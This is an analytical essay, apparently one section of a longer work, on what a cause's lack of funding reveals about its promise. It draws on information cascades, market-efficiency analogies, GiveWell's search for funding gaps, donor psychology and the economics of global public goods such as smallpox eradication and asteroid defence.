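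A cause may also have no funding because funders are waiting. In some of the models Bikhchandani and colleagues discuss, people can put off a decision to see what others do. Everyone hopes that somebody else will act first and reveal something useful, so too many wait too long. Their waiting is still weak evidence against the cause, since those with the most favourable information would be the most likely to act. But a donor who mistakes waiting for considered rejection will overestimate the evidence against the cause.

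Even when funding decisions are public, a grant of zero doesn't show how close the funder came to giving. If grant sizes reflected every small difference of opinion, outsiders could infer funders' opinions from their grants, and cascades would generally not form. But a grant can't be less than zero, so a foundation that came within one vote of funding the drug and a foundation that thought it absurd both give $0.

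### What the models leave out

The results are sensitive to how often funders examine causes and how often they back the good ones, and nobody has measured either. Also, if the donor's initial estimate of 10 percent came from experience of how neglected causes usually turn out, it already accounts for neglect, and lowering it again for the lack of funders would count the same evidence twice.

The hundredfold advantage depends on returns being logarithmic and the gift being small. A $1 million gift to a cause with a $1 million budget doubles the budget, so it does only about 70 times as much good as it would in an equally promising cause with a $100 million budget. Returns can also rise at first, even without set-up costs. For example, a campaign that persuades 40 percent of a parliament to support a new law may have changed nothing, and the money that wins the last few votes then does most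 of the good. In such a cause, a small budget can mean a small marginal impact even if funders have never considered it.

In the models, a dollar's value is only what it achieves directly, but money can also pay for finding out whether a cause is promising. With a 2 percent chance of success, paying for the parasite drug in a whole country would probably be a waste, but a small trial might not be. Trials can mislead, though, and a positive result is more likely to be wrong when promising causes are rare. Suppose donors test 100 causes, 2 of them promising, with trials that always detect a promising cause but give a false positive for 5 percent of the others. They should expect about 7 positive results, only 2 of them correct.

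Finally, the covariance model holds other people's spending fixed, but other funders may well react to what the donor does. In the cascade model, Bikhchandani and colleagues found that a better-informed person who arrives late can break a cascade, because that person has less reason to follow the others. If funders regard the donor as well informed, a first grant for the drug might persuade them to look again. The grant could then bring in much more money than the donor gave, even if the donor was wrong about the drug.

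## Do donors and foundations find the best opportunities as investors do?

Nobody has measured how often funders examine causes or back the good ones, so people rely on an analogy with the stock market, where an amateur who thinks a share is underpriced is usually wrong. The analogy is useful only if donors resemble investors in the ways that make underpriced shares hard to find.

### Profit, bets and feedback

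A trader who spots an underpriced share and buys it keeps the profit and can invest it again, so people who judge shares well come to control more of the market. A donor who spots an underfunded charity gets no money back, however well the charity does. If two foundations each give away $10 million, one wisely and one badly, both are $10 million poorer. The better one gains influence only if other people notice its record and follow its advice, as many donors have done with GiveWell.

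Traders who think a share is overpriced can also short it, which means borrowing the share, selling it and buying it back once the price has fallen. Their sales help push the price down. Donors can't short a charity, so if they think a cause gets far too much money, they can withhold their own but can't remove anyone else's. A commenter on Karnofsky's GiveWell post suggested that philanthropy may look bad mainly for this reason, with weak projects getting too much money rather than strong ones getting too little.

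Investors usually find out how their investments have done, and they bear the losses from their own mistakes. Someone who pays for a school overseas may never learn whether the pupils can read, and if the school is bad, the pupils suffer rather than the donor. Donors also lack the single measure of success that investors share. They give to both sides of the arguments over abortion and gun control, so a gift that one donor considers a success may do harm by another's standard.

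### Efficiency, inexploitability and adequacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and AI, distinguishes three claims that people tend to run together when they call a market efficient.

Economists use "efficiency" to describe prices. Microsoft's shares may jump or slump tomorrow, but public information gives an outsider no reason to expect more than the ordinary return on shares, averaged over the possible outcomes and weighted by probability. The price is efficient relative to that outsider, though perhaps not relative to a Microsoft executive.

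A market is inexploitable if nobody can profit from its mistakes, even when the mistakes are obvious. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale and 20,000 buyers who are sure that prices can only rise. Professional investors expect a slump, but they can't short a house, so prices stay too high until the slump comes. Any of those investors could buy a house on sale for half its value, however, so such bargains are rare.

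Philanthropy has no short selling either, so where some well-informed funders have money to spare, it should show the same pattern of many overfunded causes and few badly underfunded ones. A large budget may reflect the enthusiasm of a few rich donors whom everyone else thinks mistaken, whereas the lack of any budget means that even the most enthusiastic of the funders who examined the cause decided not to fund it.

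Adequacy is about what a system achieves. A health system is adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if nobody is overlooking an obvious way to do so. Yudkowsky's wife had severe winter depression, for which the standard treatment is half an hour in front of a light box. He wondered whether far more light would help, searched for studies and found none. If he had thought medical research was adequate here, he would have concluded from the lack of studies that the idea was probably bad. Instead he hung more than 100 bright bulbs around their flat, and she mostly recovered. One recovery is weak evidence that the treatment works, but trying it cost him little compared with the possible benefit.

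He did not expect the discovery to make him rich or famous. Researchers compete fiercely for grants and publications, so an outsider has little chance of getting either, even if those researchers have overlooked a good treatment. Similarly, hard work and competition among foundation staff are evidence against easy opportunities only if the staff compete to do the kind of good that the donor cares about.

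Yudkowsky traces inadequacy to three sources:

- The people who decide may not be the people who benefit. Scientists get little credit for repeating another team's trial on a larger scale, so the trial that would settle a medical question may never happen.
- People who know about a problem may have no way to convince those who could solve it. Honest and dishonest sellers of used cars both say that the car runs well, so buyers discount what either tells them. A doctor who discovers that a hospital's feeding formula harms babies has to compete for attention with hundreds of other people raising alarms.
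- Everyone may be stuck in an arrangement that nobody can profitably leave alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. Buyers and sellers may stay with a poor website for classified advertisements because everyone else is there.

One altruist can sometimes repair a system with a single fault. Suppose academics chase citations and ignore a project that would save many lives but earn no citations. If grantmakers are eager to save lives, one researcher who doesn't mind losing citations can get a grant and do the project. But if grantmakers are chasing prestige, that researcher can't get funding, and an altruistic grantmaker who joined later might find no qualified researcher. Very good opportunities are therefore most likely to remain where at least two things are wrong and a donor's money can fix only one of them. Yudkowsky also warns that anyone can invent a story about why an institution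 is inadequate, so such a story is hardly a reason to believe that a neglected cause is good.

### Why even good markets leave something to find

Financial markets cannot be perfectly efficient either. *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes a market in which traders can pay to learn something about a share's future return. Those who don't pay see only the price. Informed traders buy when the news is good, which raises the price, so others can infer part of the news from it. If others could infer all of it, those who had paid would do no better than those who hadn't, and nobody would pay. But then the price would contain no news and paying would become worthwhile again, so the price cannot keep revealing everything.

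The model settles down only if something else also moves the price. Grossman and Stiglitz let the supply of shares vary at random, so that uninformed traders can't tell whether a high price comes from good news or from scarcity. Informed traders profit from this confusion, and more people pay for information until the advantage just covers the cost. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the result is

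ρ² = 1 − (e²ᵃᶜ − 1)/n

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and the hidden information, and equals 1 if the price reveals all of it. The cost of the information is c, and a measures how much traders dislike risk. The information explains part of the variation in returns, and n is that part divided by the part it leaves unexplained. If a and n are both 1, a cost of 0.05 gives a ρ² of about 0.89 and a cost of 0.1 gives about 0.78. Once the cost reaches about 0.35, nobody pays and the price reveals nothing.

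A similar argument applies to donors. If funders had moved money until the next dollar did equal good everywhere, research into causes would be a waste, so they would stop paying for it. Then, as diseases, prices and governments changed, good opportunities would open up without anyone noticing. A donor who looks hard enough should therefore always be able to find some, and the differences in how much good a dollar does should be larger where research is expensive.

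The formula for how informative the price is doesn't include the amount of random variation in supply. More variation makes the price less informative at first, but it also makes information more profitable, so more traders pay for it until the price is as informative as before. Careless giving may leave bigger gaps for careful donors to fill, but donors don't make money by filling them, so philanthropy has no such automatic correction.

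Small donors have little reason to do research. Someone who gives $1,000 would be unwise to spend $200 worth of time comparing charities for a slight improvement. A foundation that gives $50 million, however, can recover the cost of a $200,000 study by improving its results by about 0.4 percent. A published study also helps donors who didn't pay for it, so each donor may wait for another to commission one.

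Niehaus (2020), in *A theory of good intentions*, proposes the less flattering explanation that donors want to believe they have done good rather than to do it. Someone who sponsors a child abroad and hears nothing more can imagine the child thriving at school. News could spoil this belief, so in Niehaus's model donors avoid all feedback on what their gifts have done. If an evaluation is going to appear anyway, they prefer to see it before they give, to guard against disappointment. In the model, a charity raises the most from donors who care about recipients' welfare by publicising the recipients' suffering and keeping quiet about how well its programme works. Niehaus points to laboratory studies in which people avoided learning how their choices had affected others, and to the Hewlett Foundation, which ended a $12 million initiative to promote evidence-based giving because most donors were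 not looking for the evidence.

Investors search for information until it no longer pays. If Niehaus is right, many donors would stop well before that point, even if the information were free.

### What GiveWell found when it looked

When GiveWell started, Karnofsky believed that funding went to charities with good stories, so there should be many unglamorous ways to do enormous good that nobody was funding. The search for them turned up fewer than he expected and raised his estimate of broad market efficiency.

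GiveWell's *Trying (and failing) to find more funding gaps for delivering proven cost-effective interventions* describes a 2012 search, made with the foundation Good Ventures, for well-tested health programmes that could use more money. Staff were willing to work through large organisations such as UNICEF when no small charity specialised in a programme. Good Ventures' *Searching for Funding Gaps in Immunization and Micronutrient Delivery* reports that some of the opportunities they heard about found other funders before the investigation ended. In other cases, nobody answered their follow-up questions, or the obstacle was logistics rather than money. Bednets, which protect sleepers from malarial mosquitoes, were the best example of a remaining funding gap.

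This is good evidence that one part of philanthropy is efficient, but it is the part where we would most expect efficiency, because researchers had already tested the programmes and several large institutions aimed to deliver them.

GiveWell's second example was meta-research, which tries to improve academic incentives so that researchers do work that benefits society more. GiveWell's *Meta-research* (2012) ranked it second among the organisation's priorities, after global health and nutrition. Staff had initially reviewed major foundations and found none working on it, partly because they were looking for a label that other funders didn't use. A closer look showed that several foundations were interested, and that others were funding similar projects as part of their support for a particular academic field.

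GiveWell also had reason to doubt that its efforts in meta-research had made much difference. In April 2013 it introduced the founder of the Reproducibility Initiative, a project to repeat published experiments, to Stuart Buck of the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, which later supported the project. According to a correction from Buck in Coefficient Giving's *Meta-Research Innovation Center at Stanford (METRICS)*, somebody else introduced them independently about a month later, so the connection would probably have happened anyway. Yet the other funders in the field were about as new to it as GiveWell, which suggests that philanthropy can find such opportunities but may be slow to do so. They had not filled the gap, and Coefficient Giving's *Meta-Research Update* still considered medical meta-research potentially promising because so few funders supported it.

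Some global catastrophic risks were already receiving substantial funding, although such risks seemed even more likely to be neglected because they sound far-fetched and a donor may never see a result. Governments and others were spending tens of millions of dollars on detecting asteroids, and the expected number of deaths from impacts had become fairly low. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation started a biosecurity programme in 2000 and closed it after government funding grew. According to the foundation, American spending strictly on biodefence rose from about $50 million in 2000 to $1.09 billion in the 2010 budget.

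Sloan presented the increase as a success for its programme. Karnofsky was not convinced, and the anthrax letters of 2001 are an obvious alternative explanation. The case is evidence that large funders do eventually reach strange-sounding causes. It also shows the risk of inferring too much from a small budget, because a donor who took the $50 million as the government's settled view of biological threats would have been badly wrong within ten years.

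GiveWell rarely came across a complete, compelling proposal that nobody had funded, and Karnofsky counted this as further evidence of efficiency. But he also noticed that charities tend to write proposals only after a funder has shown interest. GiveWell had already acknowledged that an area can be underfunded even when it has no projects ready to start. If scientists know that nobody pays for work on the parasite, they have no reason to spend three months writing a plan for it, and a visiting donor will find nothing to fund.

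Funding gaps also change with the money available. GiveWell (2022) reported that within about six months it had gone from having more money than it could spend at its usual standard to having too little for the opportunities it expected to find. After the United States cut foreign aid in 2025, even proven programmes lost money they had relied on. GiveWell filled about $3 million in funding gaps for preparing preventive malaria drug campaigns in five countries. It directed about $15 million to urgent needs caused by the cuts and investigated possible grants worth more than $100 million. An alert funder could quickly repair some of the damage, but it could not replace a government's budget just by knowing where money would do most good.

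### How individual donors choose

Most donors don't seem to compare charities the way investors compare returns on shares. *The Psychology of (In)Effective Altruism*, by Caviola, Schubert and Greene, describes a survey of 3,000 American donors in which only 33 percent said they did any research on the charities they considered. Only 9 percent said they gave on the basis of evidence about relative effectiveness.

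Donors may see little point in research because they think charities are similarly cost-effective. Experts estimate that the best charities working on global poverty are about 100 times as cost-effective as typical ones, whereas laypeople guess about 1.5 times. The difference can be even larger between causes. Caviola and colleagues compare the $50,000 it costs to train a guide dog with the $100 that can save one person from trachoma, a disease that causes blindness.

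But donors don't always respond to effectiveness when they know about it. In one experiment, people were willing to give about the same amount whether their money would help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 victims. In other experiments, participants were told that some charities were more effective than charities working on different causes, and many still chose the cause with the most personal appeal. Participants also approved more of other people's gifts when they were based on an emotional connection rather than an objective comparison.

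In *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, Schubert and Caviola (2024) describe a survey by Jonathan Berman and colleagues in which most people said they would rely on personal taste when choosing a restaurant or a work of art, but on objective measures when choosing an investment, a medical treatment or a phone. Schubert and Caviola argue that most people see charity as a matter of taste too. A donor who thinks this way won't take cost-effectiveness figures as evidence that they chose the wrong charity.

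Donors behave more like investors when choosing within a single cause than when choosing between causes. According to Caviola and colleagues, people think it is wrong to support a charity if another treats the same problem with a more effective medicine. They accept comparisons between two malaria charities more readily than comparisons between malaria and education. Many people also avoid charities with high administrative costs because they mistakenly believe these costs are a sign of waste. When experimenters explained the mistake, many participants gave to the more effective charity.

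Timothy Ogden instead concluded from *Money for Good*, a large survey of donors by the firm Hope Consulting, that the charity market was highly efficient at giving donors what they wanted, though he had long called it inefficient. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, he reported that donors described more than 80 percent of their giving as completely loyal, going to the same organisations year after year. They thought the charities they supported were very effective, and their only substantial complaint was how often charities asked for money. Ogden argued that better information would not move money to better charities unless donors also came to want something different.

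His conclusion assumes that satisfied donors are getting what they want. But he also says that they all believe their charities are above average, and they cannot all be right. Donors who want effective charities but are wrong about which ones are effective are not getting what they want. The experiments on administrative costs suggest that information can change some of these donors' minds, but the failure of Hewlett's initiative suggests that most will not look for it.

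This evidence doesn't show that foundations choose badly, because most of the experiments involve ordinary people making small or imaginary gifts, and a few well-informed funders can correct for many careless ones if they have enough money. Karnofsky had met many foundation officers who seemed knowledgeable, analytical and genuinely altruistic, but hardly any funders who compared whole causes by how much good they could do. GiveWell's *Effective altruism* (2013) says that when staff asked for help in choosing causes, the most common advice was to follow their passions. So a foundation may employ experts who find the best malaria programme without anyone there asking whether the money should go to malaria.

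### Grants that will look good later

Even careful experts may have reasons to pass over the best opportunities. In *The efficiency of modern philanthropy*, Christiano (2013) argued that philanthropists favour decisions that will look good in retrospect. Suppose one grant has a 90 percent chance of saving 100 lives and another has a 1 percent chance of saving 50,000. On average, the first saves 90 lives and the second saves 500. But the second fails 99 times out of 100, and colleagues of the officer who chose it may then reasonably doubt that it was ever a good idea. The same pressure discourages funding for projects whose results take thirty years to appear or are hard to trace to any one grant.

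Christiano thought that the evidence for efficiency was barely relevant to this possibility. Vaccination programmes can count the children they reach, and asteroid surveys can count the objects they find, so a funder who wants visible success has good reason to support both. The fact that they are well funded doesn't help predict whether the same funder would back a 1 percent chance of something much better. The surveys of ordinary donors don't test his claim either, because it concerns professionals who understand the odds. His account of their incentives is plausible, but how much money those incentives divert is unknown.

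A foundation could protect its staff by judging them on a large portfolio. If it made 100 independent grants of the riskier kind, it would have about a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and a single success would save more lives than 100 of the safer grants. But few foundations could afford that many, and many would lose patience before the first success.

The comparison with markets therefore holds best for delivering proven health programmes, where several rich institutions want the same result and can measure it within a few years. It is much less reliable for choices between causes, which few funders compare. It is least reliable for work that will probably fail, takes decades to show results, or mainly helps animals or future generations, whom most donors care less about. A lack of funding is much weaker evidence against a twenty-year vaccine search with a 1 percent chance of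 success than against a cheap, well-tested drug, because a foundation officer could have understood the value of the search and still turned it down.

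## Why might informed actors leave a valuable global public good unfunded?

A foundation officer may turn down a twenty-year vaccine search because it will probably fail, but a government may turn down even a project that is sure to work, because most of the benefit would go to other countries. Suppose a project costs 10 and yields benefits worth 100, shared equally among 50 countries. Together the countries would be 90 better off, but each would receive only 2, so a country that paid for the whole project would lose 8.

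Defenders of a neglected cause can point to projects like this. All 50 governments may have studied the project, understood it fully and hoped that somebody else would pay. The argument from neglect assumes that other people wanted what the donor wants, but here each government counts only its own 2 units of benefit, while the donor counts all 100.

### Why nobody pays

The theory behind the example is largely the work of two American economists, Paul Samuelson and Mancur Olson. According to *Fifty Years after Samuelson's "The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure"* (2009), Samuelson presented his theory of what governments should spend on goods that people consume collectively in a short 1954 paper. A loaf of bread is worth baking if one buyer values it at more than it costs. A street light serves everyone on the street at once, so it is worth putting up if its total benefit to them exceeds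 its cost, even if no single resident would pay for it.

Someone still has to find out what those benefits add up to, and Samuelson saw that people have reasons to give false answers. If a resident's share of the bill depends on how much they say they value the light, they will understate its value to pay less.

Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that whether a group will voluntarily pay for such a good depends mostly on the group's size. In the smallest groups, one member may gain enough to pay the whole cost alone. In somewhat larger groups, nobody gains that much, but members notice whether others contribute, so they may or may not agree to share the cost. In a very large group, one person's contribution makes no noticeable difference to anyone. Olson concluded that rational, self-interested members of such a group will give nothing unless somebody coerces them or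 offers them a separate reward. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom reports that this conclusion became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Within a country, the state can force people to pay for public goods through taxes. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), points out that no institution can do the same to countries. The United Nations cannot tax them, and they join treaties only if they want to. Treaty members can threaten countries that don't do their share, but the threat has to be credible. Two countries that share a polluted lake can each credibly threaten to start polluting again if the other does. In a group of 50, countries that stopped supplying the good to punish one free-rider might mostly hurt themselves, and the free-rider knows this.

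Six of the 50 countries in the example could still split the cost, each paying about 1.7 and gaining 2. Every country would rather be one of the other 44, so the talks may fail, and Olson thought the outcome in groups of this kind could go either way. Barrett is more hopeful about projects that a group either completes or doesn't. His example is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which several countries fund jointly although building it alone would probably not have been worthwhile for any of them. So even for the project in the example, a lack of funding is some evidence that governments doubt its value, since six governments that believed in it would have been enough to fund it.

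Free-riding does more damage when countries can supply a little of a good or a lot. Take a problem with logarithmic returns and k of $50 billion, and measure the benefits in dollars. The next dollar yields k/R in benefits worldwide, so the world should spend $50 billion a year, the point at which another dollar yields exactly one dollar. But a country that receives a share s of the benefits gains only s × k/R from the next dollar. It has no selfish reason to add anything once total spending reaches

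R = s × k

If 50 countries each receive a fiftieth of the benefits, they stop contributing at a combined $1 billion. Another dollar would still yield $50 worldwide, but the country that spent it would get back only $1.

| Who receives the benefits | Largest share of any one country today | Yearly spending | Worldwide benefit of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country | 100% | $50 billion | $1 |
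| One country receives a fifth, many small ones the rest | 20% | $10 billion | $5 |
| 50 countries equally | 2% | $1 billion | $50 |
| Future people receive nine tenths, 50 countries share the rest equally | 0.2% | $100 million | $500 |

In the second row, the country with the largest share pays the whole $10 billion, because every other country would have stopped at a lower total. Olson noticed this pattern in small groups and called it the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

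### Buyers who do not exist yet

The last row of the table includes people who are not yet born. They would give up a little of their benefit to pay for the project, but they can't send money back to the present or vote for a government that would fund it.

Some future people will exist whatever anyone does now. A government that prevents floods in 2100 helps them, and it can make them pay for the work by borrowing the money and leaving them the debt. But today's politicians make this decision, and they have little reason to care about distant disasters. According to the political scientist Daniel Drezner, politicians can be rewarded for responding to a crisis but can hardly ever claim credit for preventing one, because voters rarely consider what would have happened otherwise.

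An existential catastrophe is one that destroys humanity's long-term potential, for instance by killing everyone. Nick Bostrom treats reducing the risk of such a catastrophe as a global public good, and on his view most of the people who stand to benefit do not exist yet. The philosopher Elliott Thornley cites Bostrom's 2013 work among the sources of the argument that an existential catastrophe would be especially bad because it would prevent many future people from living happy lives.

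Thornley points out that many people reject the premise that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. When a government whose voters reject this premise leaves those generations out of its calculations, it is disagreeing with Bostrom about what is at stake, not free-riding. A donor who explains neglect this way therefore needs an independent reason to believe Bostrom rather than the voters.

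Extinction would also kill everyone now alive, and a large country would lose so many of its own people that it has a strong reason of its own to prevent it. Suppose that a $1 billion project would lower the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000. It would save an expected 3,400 American lives at about $300,000 each, so the United States could justify paying for the whole project without counting the benefits to other countries or future people. Olson makes a related point in a footnote about movements that hope to bring about a utopia, where he says that one member's minute share of the expected benefit can exceed what that member contributes if the benefit is large enough.

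If the United States declined to pay for such a project, free-riding would be a poor explanation. Perhaps officials never heard of it, or could not expect credit for preventing a disaster. But they may also have doubted the figure of 1 in 100,000, which would give the donor reason to doubt it too.

### How many countries have to act

In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, Barrett distinguishes three kinds of global public good by how many countries must help to supply them. He illustrates them with an asteroid, the climate and smallpox.

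If one country deflects an asteroid, everyone is safe, and a second spacecraft would add nothing. Similarly, one team's discovery of how to make a vaccine can serve the whole world. A country will probably supply such a good if its own benefit exceeds the entire cost. Underfunding is likely when no country gains that much, as in the example with 50 equal countries.

Climate protection depends on the total effort of all countries, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from. The table shows this case, in which each country stops too early. Trade can make the problem worse, because when some countries restrict pollution, production may move to countries that don't, and emissions there rise.

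Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link project, since a single country that failed to eliminate the virus could have reinfected all the others. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* gives the older example of an island whose inhabitants build dykes against the sea. The lowest dyke determines everyone's safety, so building one stretch much higher than the rest is pointless. A country may hold back from a weakest-link project because it expects another to fail. But once all the others have succeeded, the last country has a strong incentive to finish, because its own effort completes the project.

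Defence against an engineered disease is also a weakest-link good, according to Barrett. Each country receives only a fraction of the benefit from preventing an attack and can't rely on others to prevent one. He therefore expects countries to spend too little on prevention and more on protecting their own people, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. A large national biodefence budget could include very little for prevention, which protects everyone.

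### Asteroids and smallpox

Some global public goods get funded despite free-riding. GiveWell found that the search for dangerous asteroids already had substantial funding. In 2022 NASA also tested whether it could move an asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small body that circles a larger asteroid. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit by about half an hour.

Barrett's theory fits this case well. He imagines that astronomers find a huge asteroid due to hit the Earth in 25 years, and he is sure that the money to deflect it would appear, because it would be in a single country's interest to pay for everything. But according to a review of his book *Why Cooperate?*, such goods still tend to be undersupplied, since each capable country's leaders would rather another country paid. Undersupply seems more plausible for a search that may find nothing than for the deflection of an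 asteroid already on its way, so the fact that detection is funded doesn't prove that it is funded enough.

The asteroid case limits how much neglect free-riding can explain. When a project is cheap for a large country and needs no cooperation, somebody often pays for it, even if the danger is remote and the whole world benefits. If another project with these features has no funder, the donor has to look for a different explanation. Asteroids are unusual, though, because astronomers can calculate their orbits, so officials had less to argue about than they would with a danger that nobody has seen.

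Smallpox was a much harder case, and the world nearly missed the chance to eradicate it. In 1967 the disease still killed between 1.5 and 2 million people. Barrett uses estimates by Frank Fenner and others, who put the benefits of eradication at $1.35 billion a year in 1967 dollars. At a discount rate of 3 percent, that annual benefit, continued forever, is worth $1.35 billion ÷ 0.03, or $45 billion. International assistance came to $98 million, so the benefits were 459 times that amount. The ratio would be lower if it included what poor countries spent themselves, but it would still be above 90 if the cost were five times as high.

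Yet Fenner and colleagues concluded that the campaign came close to failure and that its resources were "only marginally adequate". Free-riding can't fully explain why funding was so tight. The United States alone gained about $150 million a year by no longer having to vaccinate its own people. By the same method, that gain is worth $5 billion, or 51 times the $98 million in total international assistance. If money had been the only obstacle, the United States should have been willing to pay the whole $98 million for even a 2 percent chance of success.

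Eradication required every country to eliminate smallpox, so money was not the only obstacle. Doubts about eradication were also reasonable, because attempts against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. Even so, a donor in 1967 who took the shortage of money as a sign that governments had found a fatal flaw would have missed one of the best investments of the century. This is a single case, which Barrett chose partly because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how often poorly funded causes are this valuable.

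### Research that companies leave alone

A rich country has more reason to fund vaccine research when its own people catch the disease. Polio was common enough in the United States that the country gained more from a vaccine than the research cost, and American researchers developed two. Both later became the main tools of the global campaign to eradicate polio. No rich country had the same reason to pay for research into diseases that affect only the tropics.

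Barrett cites an estimate that in 2000 only 10 percent of global research funds went to the 90 percent of the disease burden that affects the world's poorest people. Taken literally, this means that each unit of disease burden elsewhere attracted 81 times as much research money as a unit among the poorest. The figure is old and very broad, and like other ratios of spending to the size of a problem, it doesn't measure tractability. Poor people also benefit from research that others fund for themselves. Barrett quotes an estimate that research in industrial countries may have raised output in developing countries by about $22 billion, almost half of that year's official aid. But research on the ailments of rich countries is unlikely to produce a vaccine for a tropical disease.

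Companies would do vaccine research if they expected to earn enough from it. Governments could promise to buy a vaccine once it exists, but Barrett points out that companies may not believe them. Before the discovery, a government wants the company to spend hundreds of millions on research, but once the company has spent it, the government would like to buy the vaccine for little more than it costs to make. A company that foresees this won't start the research. A donor can infer from its refusal that it didn't expect to be paid, but can infer little about whether a vaccine is possible.

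Some research is unattractive to companies because it takes too long, even when the patients are rich. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they test a drug on patients. If a trial of a drug for advanced cancer takes 3 years, the company may have up to 17 years to sell the drug without competition. A trial of a drug that prevents cancer may have to run for 15 years before enough participants fall ill to show a difference, which leaves at most 5 years to sell it without competition. Patent extensions and other protections reduce this gap, and a company can sometimes use an early sign, such as a blood test result, instead of waiting for the disease. Still, a company may choose the drug for advanced cancer even if it believes that prevention would save more lives.

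Pandemic preparation suffers from a different failure. Early warning of an outbreak benefits every country, but the country that gives it loses trade and travel. When severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China, the authorities kept it secret, and within weeks the disease had spread around the world. International rules then required countries to report outbreaks of only plague, cholera and yellow fever, so China had no legal duty to report SARS. Countries have since improved the rules, though Barrett judged in 2006 that they still did not secure enough disease surveillance. Such a gap can persist for decades even if nobody has concluded that early warning is useless.

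### Foundations and scientists have other motives

Free-riding explains the inaction of governments and companies much better than that of philanthropists. In the example with 50 countries, a foundation that cares about people everywhere counts the full benefit of 100. It would pay the 10 by itself unless it knew of something better to do with the money. Olson admitted that his theory was "not at all sufficient" for lobbies that speak for people other than their own supporters. One could rescue it by supposing that donors give in order to feel morally worthy, but he saw that this could explain any gift, so no gift could refute the theory.

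The history of polio supports the objection. The United States had enough to gain from a vaccine for its government to pay for the research, but a private charity, the March of Dimes, funded both vaccines. Its donors had some self-interest, since their own children could catch polio. But each gift made almost no difference to the chance of a vaccine, so under Olson's theory self-interested parents would have kept their money and waited for others to give.

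Scientists can also gain from supplying a public good. Although everyone can use a published discovery for free, the scientist who made it gets the credit. Olson calls a reward that goes only to those who contribute a selective incentive. If a question is interesting, cheap to study and easy to publish on, the fact that everyone would share the answer doesn't explain why nobody has studied it. That fact better explains the neglect of work that brings no such reward, such as repeating old experiments, or that needs more money than scientists and foundations can raise.

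Foundations can free-ride on each other to a limited extent. Each may prefer that another pay for a good project so that it can spend its own money on something else. But a foundation that wants the project to happen gains nothing by waiting once it is clear that nobody else will fund it. Cost matters more than free-riding. No foundation can afford a project that needs $50 billion a year, so whether such a project is neglected may depend entirely on governments.

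The donor considering the parasite drug should therefore ask who the five funders were. If they were governments of rich countries where nobody catches the disease, they might have refused however good the drug was, and the chance that it is promising stays close to 10 percent. If they were foundations that exist to help poor people anywhere, free-riding is unlikely to explain their refusals, so five careful and independent refusals still lower the chance to 2 percent.

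### The same failure can defeat the donor

Even when free-riding fully explains why a problem is neglected, it may make the problem hard to solve. If it does, a donor has reason to lower their estimate of the problem's tractability.

Climate treaties show how money can fail to secure a global public good. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed in 1997, set limits on the emissions of rich countries. The United States never joined. Canada signed, but its emissions were more than 30 percent above its limit when Barrett wrote his article for Resources. A donor could have paid for excellent research into the right limits without giving either country a reason to respect them. In a weakest-link project, money can achieve even less. The last natural case of smallpox occurred in Somalia in 1977, when the country had a government that could help isolate the patient and vaccinate his contacts. That government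 fell in 1991, and Barrett doubted that the world could have eradicated smallpox after such a collapse.

A donor's gift can also cause governments to give less. In the third row of the table, 50 countries together spend $1 billion and stop there because each would gain less than a dollar from spending another dollar. If a donor adds $100 million, the countries cut their own contributions by $100 million, and total spending stays at $1 billion. Only a gift of more than $1 billion would raise the total. Real governments don't adjust their budgets so exactly, but Barrett expects the same kind of response, in which countries do less when another does more. This can't happen when nobody is spending anything, because there is nothing to cut. So a donor may achieve more by funding a problem that gets no money than by adding to a small public budget, even if the two problems are equally promising.

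A donor's prospects are best when it can supply the missing effort without anyone's cooperation. A vaccine formula, for example, is useful once someone finds it, even if governments would not have shared the cost of the search. But someone still has to make and deliver the doses, and for a disease that mainly affects poor people, that requires more money.

Sometimes a donor or government can change the incentives that leave a public good unfunded. In the 1980s, protecting the ozone layer posed much the same problem as protecting the climate, because each country preferred that others give up the chemicals that destroyed it. Rich countries had more to gain from protecting it than poor ones. Amendments to the Montreal Protocol in 1990 compensated developing countries for the extra cost of complying, and the treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Barrett reports that countries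 are eliminating almost 100 harmful chemicals as a result. A philanthropist could not have imposed trade restrictions, but could have paid for research into substitutes or for treaty design. In such cases the best opportunity may be to change the incentives that cause the neglect, and its value depends on whether governments will accept the change.

### Worthless public goods go unfunded too

Suppose instead that the project, which costs 10, would yield benefits worth only 5. Each of the 50 countries would gain 0.1, and again none would pay for it alone. The donor sees no funding in either case. If governments are equally likely to refuse the good project and the bad one, the likelihood ratio of their refusals is 1, and the donor's initial estimate of 10 percent stays at 10 percent. The public-goods reply can therefore give the donor a reason not to lower the estimate, but not a reason to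 raise it. For this reason, Barrett counts a missing public good as a failure only if the world would have been better off with it.

A cause that benefits the whole world, and mostly people not yet born, may go unfunded because of who benefits, but this doesn't show that the cause is worth funding. A useless scheme to protect future people would lack funders for the same reason. Donors can easily miss this because the explanation is so satisfying. Once they understand why nobody is paying, they may feel that the case for the cause has become stronger.

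Free-riding does help a donor compare problems that governments have already assessed accurately. In the table, countries spend s × k, so the next dollar yields k ÷ (s × k), or 1/s, and k drops out. Suppose two problems each affect 50 countries equally, and one receives $1 billion a year and the other $100 million. The first has a k of $50 billion and the second a k of $5 billion, but the next dollar yields $50 in both, so the difference in budgets gives the donor no reason to prefer the second. A problem that mostly affects future people is a better prospect, because present governments receive a smaller share of the benefits and stop funding it sooner.

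The donor can often estimate that share by asking who benefits and whether they can pay. Whether the project would work is a separate question that needs evidence about the project itself. Eradicating yellow fever, like eradicating smallpox, was a weakest-link public good that required cooperation between countries. But smallpox had no animal host, whereas monkeys in the forests of Brazil carry yellow fever, and mosquitoes pass it from them to people. When scientists discovered this, they abandoned the attempt, because no amount of money for vaccinating people would have removed the virus from the forest.

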